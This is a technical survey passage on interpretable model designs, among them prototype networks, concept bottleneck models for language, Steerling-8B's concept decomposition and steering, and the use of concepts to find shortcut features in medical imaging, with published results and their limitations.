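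On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network it was built from, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow had a similarity score of 3.95 with the head of another clay-colored sparrow and 1.45 with the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

A prototype network can show a birdwatcher two birds' heads side by side, with a similarity score and a weight, but not whether the score reflects their colour, their shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation of each prototype by changing properties such as hue, texture or contrast across the whole image and recording how the similarity changes.

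### When the network's similarity differs from a person's

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if the network and a person find the same patches similar. They used CUB to test whether the network can match patches that look different to a person, and whether it can fail to match patches that look alike.

First, they looked for patches that a ProtoPNet scores as similar but people do not. They searched for pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels, too small for a person to notice, that would move a prototype's best match to a different part of the bird. In one example, a head prototype then matched the bird's stomach. On 200 correctly classified photographs, the search succeeded for at least one of the five strongest prototypes in 99.5% of cases with one network and 93.0% with another. Training on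 altered images cut these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 20 percentage points.

Then they looked for patches that people find similar but the network scores as different. They applied heavy JPEG compression, which is hard to see, to the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species. One network identified 80.2% of test birds when the test photographs had the same compression, but only 44.8% when they did not. It had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, while its explanations showed heads and wings. Compressing random photographs from all species during training largely removed the gap.

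The JPEG result is more worrying because nobody has to attack the network. A hospital could create the same problem by collecting healthy and diseased scans from different machines.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) changed the prototypes in ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and passes information between them. They replaced every bird prototype with the closest patch from a set of car photographs and briefly retrained the model. With the best of three underlying networks, accuracy on birds fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. One of the altered model's explanations matched a bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

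The car patches were chosen because their activations were close to the original prototypes, so using them changed the computation little. The result therefore does not mean that the model recognises birds by their resemblance to cars. But the pictures changed completely, so high accuracy is not evidence that they describe what the model detects. Replacing a CBM's concepts with random words exposes the same weakness.

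### Boxes that mark the wrong region

To mark the part of a photograph that matches a prototype, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) points out that one grid position in a deep network may depend on the entire photograph. A box may therefore appear to show a match between tree branches when the score also depends on the bird. Saliency methods that trace the score back to the pixels identified the relevant regions more faithfully, and many apparent cases of reliance on the background disappeared when they were used.

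Drawing the matching region more accurately doesn't stop the network from using pixels outside it. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this happens by altering only the pixels outside the box, searching for changes that would lower the strongest prototype's similarity. They also tried to reduce the problem by hiding random rectangles of the training images, and by running the network a second time with everything outside the matching region masked and penalising any change in the similarity map.

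The table shows ProtoPNet and three successors. TesNet uses a different measure of similarity, ProtoPool lets species share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. Each cell gives the result before and after the best version of the repair.

| Model | Fall in the top prototype's similarity | Accuracy on altered photographs | Accuracy on original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
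| ProtoPNet | 23.7% → 1.7% | 68.2% → 74.0% | 76.4% → 76.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% → 0.1% | 75.8% → 81.5% | 81.6% → 82.6% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% → 8.4% | 76.0% → 77.4% | 80.8% → 81.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% → 1.7% | 70.4% → 78.0% | 82.5% → 82.9% |

The repair cost no accuracy, though the second pass lengthened training by about 40%. It hardly helped ProtoPool.

Vision transformers make the problem worse because they mix information across the whole image. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five part-based and prototype-based transformers by processing each explained region alone. On CUB, accuracy fell by 33 to 48 points for four of them and 82 for ProtoViT. Some of this loss may come from the unfamiliar input, but retraining the models on isolated regions recovered only part of it. Tomczyk and colleagues also painted over individual parts with a uniform colour.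 The models still gave those parts 75% to 95% of their original evidence, which must have come from elsewhere in the image.

IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts and processes each part, and each of the 15 pairs of parts, separately. The score for a species is the exact sum of these 21 terms. The effects its explanations predicted for removing a part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual effects, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. The model's average accuracy over 11 datasets was higher than that of the models that mix information from different parts, although its main version also uses a very large underlying network. The step that outlines the parts still uses features of the whole image, and a reader cannot tell which property of a wing produced the wing's score.

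Prototypes can also repeat each other. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), they tend to gather on the single most informative region, so all ten prototypes a reader sees may show the same head. *OPAL* (2026) forces the prototypes of a class to be orthogonal in activation space, but two orthogonal prototypes can still respond to the same part of a bird.

### What people make of the explanations

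*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Most participants were not machine learning experts, and the studies hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. In the other task, they saw four possible predictions, each with its explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. They were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for random guessing. With Grad-CAM, a kind of saliency map, they were right 71.2% of the time.

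Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores and no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to this design because people give unreliable answers when asked to rate a vague quality such as similarity numerically. It also objects that the studies hid the similarity scores and showed each species' prototypes separately, although the model weighs all of them together. The first objection weakens the evidence from the similarity ratings, but not from the task of choosing among four predictions. Showing the scores in that task would have let participants pick the highest total without looking at the pictures. However, the result applies only to simplified explanations and to people who are not birders.

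### Attaching concept names to prototypes

Prototypes have pictures but no names, and the concepts in a CBM have names but no pictures. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, combine the two. Their model works in four steps:

1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts.
2. The model matches each part to one of its learned prototypes.
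3. Each prototype has a fixed list of concepts, and the part receives that list.
4. A label predictor computes the answer from these concepts, rounded to present or absent.

A user can read the whole dictionary as a table with a picture and a list of concepts in each row. If only two prototypes carry the concept "red", "red" means "looks like either of their pictures". To keep the pictures faithful to what the model computes, the model re-encodes each prototype from its own picture, so the prototype cannot hold information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, it also swaps every prototype for the closest real image part.

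The table can also be edited. When Colamonaco and colleagues trained on coloured digits with some wrong concept labels, some prototypes ended up with the wrong names. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and renaming them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Each correction applies to every future image that matches the prototype, while an ordinary intervention applies to only one image.

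Accuracy was close to that of an ordinary CBM. On CUB, the two models identified 63.4% and 63.6% of the birds. On celebrity faces, concept accuracy fell from 81.3% to 78.5%. More prototypes would help, but they would also make the table longer for the user.

Two problems remain. For CUB, the researchers skipped the segmentation and treated the whole photograph as a single part, so a row shows an entire bird beside a list of concepts, and readers cannot tell whether "striped chest" depends on the chest. "Looks like" also still means closeness in the network's activations, which Hoffmann and colleagues found to differ from human judgement, so seeing the prototype's picture does not tell readers which inputs will match it.

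### Self-explaining networks

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from the linear classifier and let its weights change with the input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

One network computes the concept scores h from the input x, and another computes a weight θ for each score. The reader sees the product of each score and its weight, together with the training images that score highest on each concept. Knab and colleagues note that nothing requires the learned concepts to match human ones, so the reader has to guess what each one means. Both networks are also as opaque as any other neural network.

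The formula alone guarantees nothing. Any network F fits it with a single concept that always equals 1 and a weight of θ(x) = F(x). Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require the weights to be stable, meaning that they change little between inputs whose concept scores are close:

‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖ for every x near x₀

Here L is a constant that may depend on x₀. If the weights were constant near an input, the gradient of f would be θ₁∇h₁ + … + θₖ∇hₖ, so training penalises the difference between this sum and the actual gradient. Suppose h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, so f(x) = x². At x = 3 the explanation gives a weight of 3, but the output rises at a rate of 6, so the penalty is the difference, 3.

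The penalty encourages stability on the training examples but does not ensure it elsewhere. In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) found small changes to the input that substantially changed the explanation but not the prediction. A diagnostic model could therefore give two nearly identical patients the same diagnosis with different explanations.

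### Neural additive models

A neural additive model, introduced by Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2021) in *Neural Additive Models*, gives each input feature its own small network and adds up the results:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each small network receives a single number, so a plot of its output against that number shows everything it does. For a model of hospital risk, the reader sees one curve for age, another for blood pressure and so on, and can compute any prediction by reading a value off each curve. A linear label predictor is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

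An additive model is the most transparent of the four designs, but its input features must already be meaningful to people. A curve for the brightness of one pixel would be useless, so an image model would first have to predict concepts, and that step would still be opaque.

The curves can also mislead when features are correlated. Suppose two features always have the same value, x, and the true score is x. The curves f₁ = x and f₂ = 0 fit perfectly, but so do f₁ = 5x and f₂ = −4x, which make the second feature appear to lower the score. Real features are seldom identical, but when they are strongly correlated, very different curves can still fit almost equally well. Training many models from different random starts and plotting their curves together shows where the data don't determine the shape.

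Interactions cause a different error. Suppose two drugs are harmless alone and raise a patient's risk by 1 when taken together, and all four combinations are equally common. The additive model with the smallest squared error predicts:

| Drugs taken | True risk | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| One | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The additive model's curves show each drug adding 0.5 to the risk, which is wrong for every patient. Adding a term for each pair of features solves this case but requires more plots, since the number of pairs grows from 15 with six features to 190 with 20. IsoPartFormer has the same structure, summing over parts and pairs.

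### Concept whitening

*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) changes a single layer of an ordinary network. The layer first whitens its activations, shifting and rescaling them so that every entry has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two entries are correlated. Any rotation keeps whitened activations uncorrelated, so the rotation can be set to give example pictures of each concept high values on that concept's own axis. Training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the rotation.

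Like TCAV, the method needs only a set of example images for each concept. A user can see how strongly an image scores on each named axis and which images score highest. The later layers remain opaque and also receive the unnamed axes, so the named axes do not explain the whole decision.

An axis may also respond to concepts other than its own, because the axes must be at right angles even when the concept directions are not. Suppose the directions for "striped" and "yellow" are 60 degrees apart after whitening. The best rotation puts each axis 15 degrees from its concept. An activation of length 1 that points towards "yellow" then has a value of cos 75°, or 0.26, on the "striped" axis.

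To test an axis, an analyst should measure how well its values separate new pictures that contain the axis's concept from those that don't. The analyst should then repeat this for every other concept, using pictures in which the concepts vary independently. Ideally, the AUC would be near 1 for the axis's own concept and near 0.5 for the others. The whitened axes that Mahinpei and colleagues tested on digits failed the second part of this test, because each concept's representation could predict the other concepts.

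### Choosing a design

| Design | Fits when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype network | Classes differ in visible parts, and nobody has concept labels | People cannot judge by eye whether two patches match, as with many medical scans |
| Prototype network with isolated parts | The explanation must show which region supplied the evidence | The label depends on the whole scene |
| Prototype-grounded concept model | Concept labels exist, and someone will check and edit the table | The image cannot be cut into meaningful parts |
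| Self-explaining network | The aim is to explore what a model has learned | Similar cases must receive similar explanations |
| Neural additive model | The inputs are a modest number of meaningful measurements | The inputs are raw pixels, or the label depends on interactions among many features |
| Concept whitening | A developer wants to follow a few concepts inside an image network | Users need to correct concepts or see everything behind a decision |

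## Building concept bottlenecks into language models

Most of the models described so far choose one answer from a fixed set, such as a species or a grade of arthritis. Language models can do this too, for example when they classify reviews as positive or negative, and concept bottleneck models can be about as accurate as ordinary models on such tasks. A model that writes text must instead choose each word from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and no list of concepts is enough to determine that choice.

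### Sorting texts by their concepts

In 2023 Ludan and colleagues introduced the text bottleneck model. GPT-4 proposes the concepts and scores each text for them, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the scores. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as adding concepts in rounds, guided by the texts that the linear classifier gets wrong. The method has no concept encoder of its own, so GPT-4 must also score every new text.

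That makes the method expensive. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, note that it had been applied to only about 250 texts per dataset. Scoring 560,000 encyclopedia entries for 476 concepts, one query at a time, would take 267 million queries. Their own model, CB-LLM, needs one query per class:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class.
2. A sentence-embedding model turns every text and every concept into a vector. The dot product of the two vectors is the text's score for that concept.
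3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a class other than the text's own.
4. A pretrained language model with a new concept layer learns to reproduce the corrected scores.
5. A linear label predictor learns to name the class from the concept layer, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

The table compares its accuracy with that of an ordinary RoBERTa, the language model Sun and colleagues built it on. The third row shows their scaled-down version of the earlier approach. For this version, a language model scored the concepts for only 1,000 texts per dataset.

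| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLM without step 3 | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Concepts scored by a language model | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

Step 3 closes almost the whole gap, but it uses the correct class labels to do so. A positive review that complains about the price gets a score of zero for "overpriced", because ChatGPT listed that concept for negative reviews. The concept layer therefore partly learns to recognise the class, much as VLG-CBM's did when its detector looked for a concept only in images of certain classes. Retraining with random words in place of the concepts would show how much the accuracy depends on the concepts' meaning.

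Sun and colleagues tested one concept, "overpriced", by deleting it, which changed the model's answer on 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, mentioned high prices. So the unit mostly tracks what its name describes, although the other 21% may contain different complaints.

Bhan and colleagues wanted a bottleneck with as few concepts as the task allows. Their method, CT-CBM, starts from a language model that somebody has already trained to classify the texts:

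1. A small language model notes the topics of each text. Software groups similar topics into candidate concepts, and the small model names each group.
2. Each candidate gets a CAV, computed as the difference between two average activations. Its score is its importance to the classifier multiplied by how well the CAV detects it.
3. The bottleneck starts with enough high-scoring concepts to cover at least 99% of the training texts. Bhan and colleagues train it in two versions, one of which also has a side channel.
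4. If the version without the side channel reaches at least 95% of the other's performance, training stops and the side channel goes. Otherwise the bottleneck gains more concepts.

Bhan and colleagues report that, on five datasets and three underlying models, CT-CBM matched the accuracy of its competitors, including CB-LLM, with fewer concepts and more accurate concept detection. However, the scoring in step 2 favours common concepts because its detection rule marks half of all texts as having the concept. If only 5% of texts have it, at most a tenth of the marked texts can have it, and the F1 score cannot exceed 0.18. The stopping rule also measures only performance, so a bottleneck whose scores leak the label could satisfy it with an incomplete list of concepts.

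### Why writing text is harder

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary. To continue "The striped bird flew back to its", it needs the topic, the grammar of the sentence and, after "ne", the spelling of "nest". Nobody could list and label everything that affects the next token, so the concept list of a model that generates text is always incomplete.

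Sun and colleagues therefore placed unnamed units beside the concept layer in their text-generation version, as in a hybrid CBM. To keep concept information out of the unnamed units, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from those units, while training the units to make its predictions uninformative. They built the model on Llama-3-8B and used each dataset's classes as its concepts, so the news version had four: world, sport, business and technology.

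They then set one concept's unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated 100 tokens from the model without a prompt, and used a separate classifier to check whether the text belonged to the chosen class.

| Share of texts in the chosen class | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra training | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Without it | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
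| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Without the extra training, the concept units had much less influence, a weakness shared by hybrid CBMs for images. The extra training made the text somewhat less fluent. Sun and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to another language model. It was 13.0 for the Yelp texts, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama, although the concept model did slightly better on encyclopedia entries. The models have between 2 and 14 concepts, so the unnamed units must supply nearly everything else that a sentence needs, and a reader learns little from the concepts beyond the sentence's general subject.

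### Steerling-8B: an exact sum for every token

Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, uses a similar design with far more concepts. It has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts, and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Unlike most language models, which learn to predict the next token, Steerling learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

Up to its last layer, Steerling is close to an ordinary transformer. It produces an activation h of 4,096 numbers for each position in the text. An ordinary model would multiply h by a table of weights to get a score for every token. Madsen and colleagues first split it into three parts:

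h = k̂ + û + ε

- **The named part, k̂.** Each named concept has a learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The model estimates how likely each concept is at this position and adds up the vectors, weighted by these probabilities.
- **The unnamed part, û.** The model builds this in the same way from 101,196 concepts that it learns without labels.
- **The residual, ε.** This is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two parts.

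The score of a token y is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so it splits in the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the list of weights for that token. The first two terms split further, into one contribution per concept. In the later stages of training the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each position, so an explanation has at most 160 contributions and a residual.

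Suppose the three terms for "nest" are 3, 4 and 1, which gives a score of 8. Madsen and colleagues summarise such splits by the concept share, the size of the first two terms relative to all three. Here it is 7/8, or 0.875. But the named concepts supply only 3/8 of the score, or 0.375, while concepts without labels supply 4/8, or 0.5.

Steerling's measured concept share averages 0.876 on text held out from training. This share includes both named and unnamed concepts, and none of the paper's four interpretability measures separates the two. The named concepts may therefore account for a large or small part of a typical score, but no more than 0.876 of it.

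The sum is exact even if the concepts are wrong, because the residual is by definition the remainder. If the model overestimated some named concepts, so that their term was 5 instead of 3, the residual would become −1 and the score would still be 8. The concept share would even rise to 9/10. Showing that the concept labels are correct therefore requires separate evidence.

### Labelling 1.5 trillion tokens

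Madsen and colleagues found no existing concept list broad enough for a general language model, so they made one. A language model attached 14 million different short tags to 44 million passages. Software sorted these tags into 80,000 clusters and dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones. The language model named each remaining cluster. Software then compared the names and descriptions to find near-duplicates, and the language model wrote one new name for each merged group. Adding about 126 labels for tone, demographic references and matters relevant to alignment gave the 33,732 concepts. A smaller model trained on the results then labelled 11 billion passages.

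Nine annotators who saw only the words most typical of a concept found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and called 17% incoherent or noisy. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, the library's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The labels on individual passages are weaker. A language model rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.62 for the original tags.

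Training combines four losses:

- **Language loss.** The model must fill in the hidden tokens.
- **Concept loss.** A label applies to a whole passage, so the model only has to detect the concept somewhere in it. If it gives the concept a probability of 0.5 at one hidden token and 0.2 at another, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and the loss compares this with the label.
- **Reconstruction loss.** The unnamed part must match what is left of h after subtracting the named part computed from the true labels.
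- **Independence loss.** This penalises correlation between the named and unnamed parts.

The concept probabilities could still leak information, because the language loss also shapes them. Independent training would avoid this, but a language model trained only on true concepts would be unprepared for its own imperfect predictions. As a compromise, Madsen and colleagues at first always give the model the named part built from the true labels. They then lower the probability of this substitution to 0.5 during pretraining and to zero in a later stage of 150 billion tokens.

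In a trial with a model of about a billion parameters, letting the probability fall to zero during pretraining did not affect language ability but weakened the link between concepts and words. A judge rated how well the tokens that each concept favours match its name. The rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the probability stayed at 0.5.

### What the bottleneck costs

To measure how the concept parts affect loss, Madsen and colleagues trained models of roughly 10 million to 5 billion parameters with and without them, using both the usual next-token design and Steerling's. For each amount of computation, they found the model size with the lowest loss, then fitted how that loss falls as computation grows. It fell slightly faster with the concept parts. For next-token models, it was proportional to C^−0.070 with them and C^−0.060 without them, where C is the amount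 of computation.

They do not conclude that concepts make models learn better. The concept list is equally long at every model size, so it burdens the smallest models most. The concept parts make up about 89% of parameters in those models, compared with 4% in Steerling. The tests suggest that the penalty for using concepts does not grow with model size, at least up to a few billion parameters.

It is less clear how much the bottleneck reduces performance at 8 billion parameters, because there is no standard model trained on the same data to compare with Steerling. Madsen and colleagues compare it with six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling averages 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for the other six, a relative gap of about 11%. It beats the two weakest, LLaMA 2 and an early DeepSeek model, and trails the best,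 OLMo 2, by almost 16 points. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, compared with 45.4% for five comparable models.

Madsen and colleagues trace part of the gap to two causes unrelated to concepts. The training corpus contained little mathematics and code, and the schedule hid too many tokens late in pretraining. Correcting both raised the average score on a related set of benchmarks by about ten points.

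Training without the residual hurts performance more clearly. A model of about a billion parameters trained this way had much worse loss throughout, and its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a story, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. The two results are compatible because the post describes removing the residual from a finished model that had been trained with it, with the residual switched off at random at times. The finished model seldom needs the residual on those benchmarks, but a model that never had one learned less.

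### Turning a concept up or down

Because each concept has a vector, a user can try to steer the model by adding that vector to its activations. Madsen and colleagues tested this late in pretraining on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt with nothing added, with the concept's name and description added to the prompt, and with the vector added to its activations. A language model scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well it was written. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either is low.

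| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Adding the vector, late pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Adding the vector, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In the first test, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but damaged the text, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute both problems to pretraining, which did not include added vectors.

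The further training included short phases that taught the model to respond to one. Steering improved on both scores, but its combined score only matched prompting's on the earlier model. The later comparison did not include prompting, and the better model may also follow prompts better.

Steering is also less exact than the sum implies. The method adds the vector at every layer from a chosen one onwards, so its effect passes through ordinary transformer layers before it reaches the concepts. The exact sum predicts the effect of editing a concept at the last step, but not the effect of these earlier changes.

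Subtracting the vector for academic publishing to turn that concept down lowered the scores of words about publishing, but it also raised the scores of unrelated words whose vectors pointed the opposite way, such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only from the scores of words the concept favours.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) applied concept control to prompts that ask for harmful content, such as instructions for explosives. The company suppressed the concepts active in harmful answers, or copied in the concept values of the sentence "I cannot help with that". The share of prompts with harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%, a larger drop than the company got by fine-tuning a different model on 10,000 examples. This was a first, in-house test on Steerling, a model without safety training. The post does not report how often the method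 made Steerling refuse harmless requests, which copying in a refusal could easily cause.

### Could frontier models be built this way?

The best argument for using such a design in the largest models is that the concept parts take up a smaller share of the parameters as the model grows. With a list of the same length, they would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. The interpretability measures also improved with scale in the tests. Another advantage over sparse autoencoders, whose entries change from one training run to the next, is that Steerling's concept names exist before training starts, so two runs share the same vocabulary.

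But the sum covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that "nest" scored highly because a concept about bird habitats was active, but not why that concept was active, which depends on 32 layers as opaque as those of any other transformer. A CBM for images likewise doesn't explain how it gets from the pixels to "striped chest". This limitation matters more in a model that works through a problem internally, since most of the reasoning happens before the last step.

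The usefulness of an explanation also depends on the kind of concepts it lists. Madsen and colleagues describe their list as mostly topics of the passages in the training data, and only about eight labels concern alignment. If a model drafted a misleading contract, an explanation that listed contract law and a formal tone would be correct, but it wouldn't warn a lawyer that the contract was misleading.

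Three-quarters of the concepts also start without names. Someone could name them after training, but that has the same difficulties as naming the entries of a sparse autoencoder.

Another objection, raised in a forum post that shares the release's title, *Steerling-8B*, is that a loss that aligns the activations with labelled concepts could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. Steerling uses the concepts to calculate every score, so the objection does not hold in its simplest form. It could still hold in a subtler form, because an error in the named part can cancel against the other parts and leave the answer unchanged, as in the example with 5, 4 and −1. Switching off the residual at random during training and penalising correlation between the named and unnamed parts both discourage such cancelling, but neither rules it out. A good test would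 be to edit single named concepts at the last step, without adjusting the other parts, and check whether the text changes as expected from their names.

Later training may also make the labels less reliable. Instruction tuning raised the concept share slightly, to 0.893, but the measure of overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86, its worst value at any stage. Frontier developers also train their models at length with rewards for good answers, a stage that Madsen and colleagues did not include. Rewards could cause concept leakage, as the label loss does in a jointly trained CBM.

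*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys other designs, some of which make parts of the model interpretable that Steerling does not. Weight-sparse transformers are trained with most of their connections set to zero, so that each task uses a small circuit that a researcher can trace from layer to layer. This addresses the computation before the last step, but the circuits are unlabelled, and the models are less capable, run inefficiently on current hardware and are hard to scale. One workaround is to train a sparse model and an ordinary model together, with linear maps between their activations, and use the sparse model to explain the ordinary one. The explanation then depends on the accuracy of the maps.

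Prototype layers replace the named concepts with examples. In PRISM, a 2026 design that Madsen and colleagues describe, each prediction is a mixture of a few learned prototypes, and each prototype stands for a group of similar training passages. A reader can see which examples the model drew on without having to estimate this afterwards, but still has to work out what the passages in a group have in common, as with the birds' heads in ProtoPNet. Steerling's search for related training text is weaker evidence of what the model drew on, because it returns passages that resemble the output and does not measure whether they influenced it.

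Gao and colleagues also cover Backpack language models, which give every word several fixed vectors, one for each shade of meaning, and predict the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. Editing one vector changes how the model uses that meaning everywhere. The weights still come from an opaque network, and a plain sum may miss meanings that arise only when words combine.

According to the survey, researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale. Gao and colleagues also warn that a built-in explanation can be plausible and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

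## Finding and removing shortcuts with concepts

In ISIC 2019, a large collection of skin-lesion photographs, colourful band-aids tend to appear beside benign lesions, while rulers and dermatologists' skin markings tend to appear beside malignant ones. A network learning to recognise melanoma from these photographs can lower its training loss by detecting rulers. The ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the task itself. Testing on photographs from the same collection does not expose the problem, because they contain the same pattern.

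To remove a shortcut, a developer has to suspect it, confirm that the network relies on it, correct the network, and test again on data where the shortcut fails. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) went through this cycle three times with VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They corrected the network by training its last layers further, with a penalty on the gradient of its output at the pixels that showed a skin marking, band-aid or ruler. They then tested it again by cutting these objects out of some photographs and pasting them into others.

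| Shortcuts corrected so far | Accuracy with pasted skin marking | With pasted band-aid | With pasted ruler | Unaltered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 71.5% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Skin marking | 72.2% | 72.6% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Skin marking, band-aid | 72.3% | 74.6% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| All three | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

Each correction raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points where the shortcut it targeted failed, and barely lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs. But the final network was still 5 to 8 points less accurate on photographs with pasted objects, which may partly be because the objects cover parts of the lesion.

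### Suspecting a shortcut

Concept tests are better at confirming a suspected shortcut than at finding an unknown one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, after giving images of one class a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if adding it to images of other classes made the network choose the marked class more than 85% of the time.

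When the researchers tested the tag, the stripes and the blur by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When they tested only ordinary clinical concepts, the scores of a faulty network did not differ significantly from those of a sound one.

They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use. People who saw TCAV scores for a faulty network gave it a median rating of 3 without a warning about shortcuts and 2 with one. People who saw no explanation gave it a median rating of 4 with or without the warning. Only the warned participants with TCAV scores rejected the faulty network. The warning also lowered the median rating of a sound network from 4 to 3 among people with TCAV scores, so part of the effect may have been general distrust. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare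 explanation methods and concludes more hopefully that some of them may reveal unknown shortcuts.

Other methods look for shortcuts without a list of names. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) computed which parts of each image, or which units of a layer, contributed most to the prediction, then clustered the results within each class. A cluster far from the others may contain images that the network classifies for an unusual reason. For the ImageNet class "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters showed ordinary examples, while the third most distinct showed men's bare upper bodies, so a person has to judge which clusters matter.

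Clustering also misses some shortcuts. In a set of children's hand X-rays, Pahde and colleagues found that networks used the "L" marker that radiologists place beside the hand. The images are scaled to make all hands a similar size, so the marker looks larger beside a younger child's hand. They found this shortcut by inspecting the image regions that mattered most to individual units, but clustering did not show it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) add in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that a very strong shortcut may not look unusual, because the network uses it for so much of the class.

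Once a developer has a few examples of a shortcut, they can use a CAV to find more. The dot product of the CAV with each image's activation gives a score for ranking the whole collection. In the 2025 study, high-scoring photographs contained rulers that nobody had labelled. Labels found this way also identify the group of images on which to re-test the network.

### Confirming it when concepts are correlated

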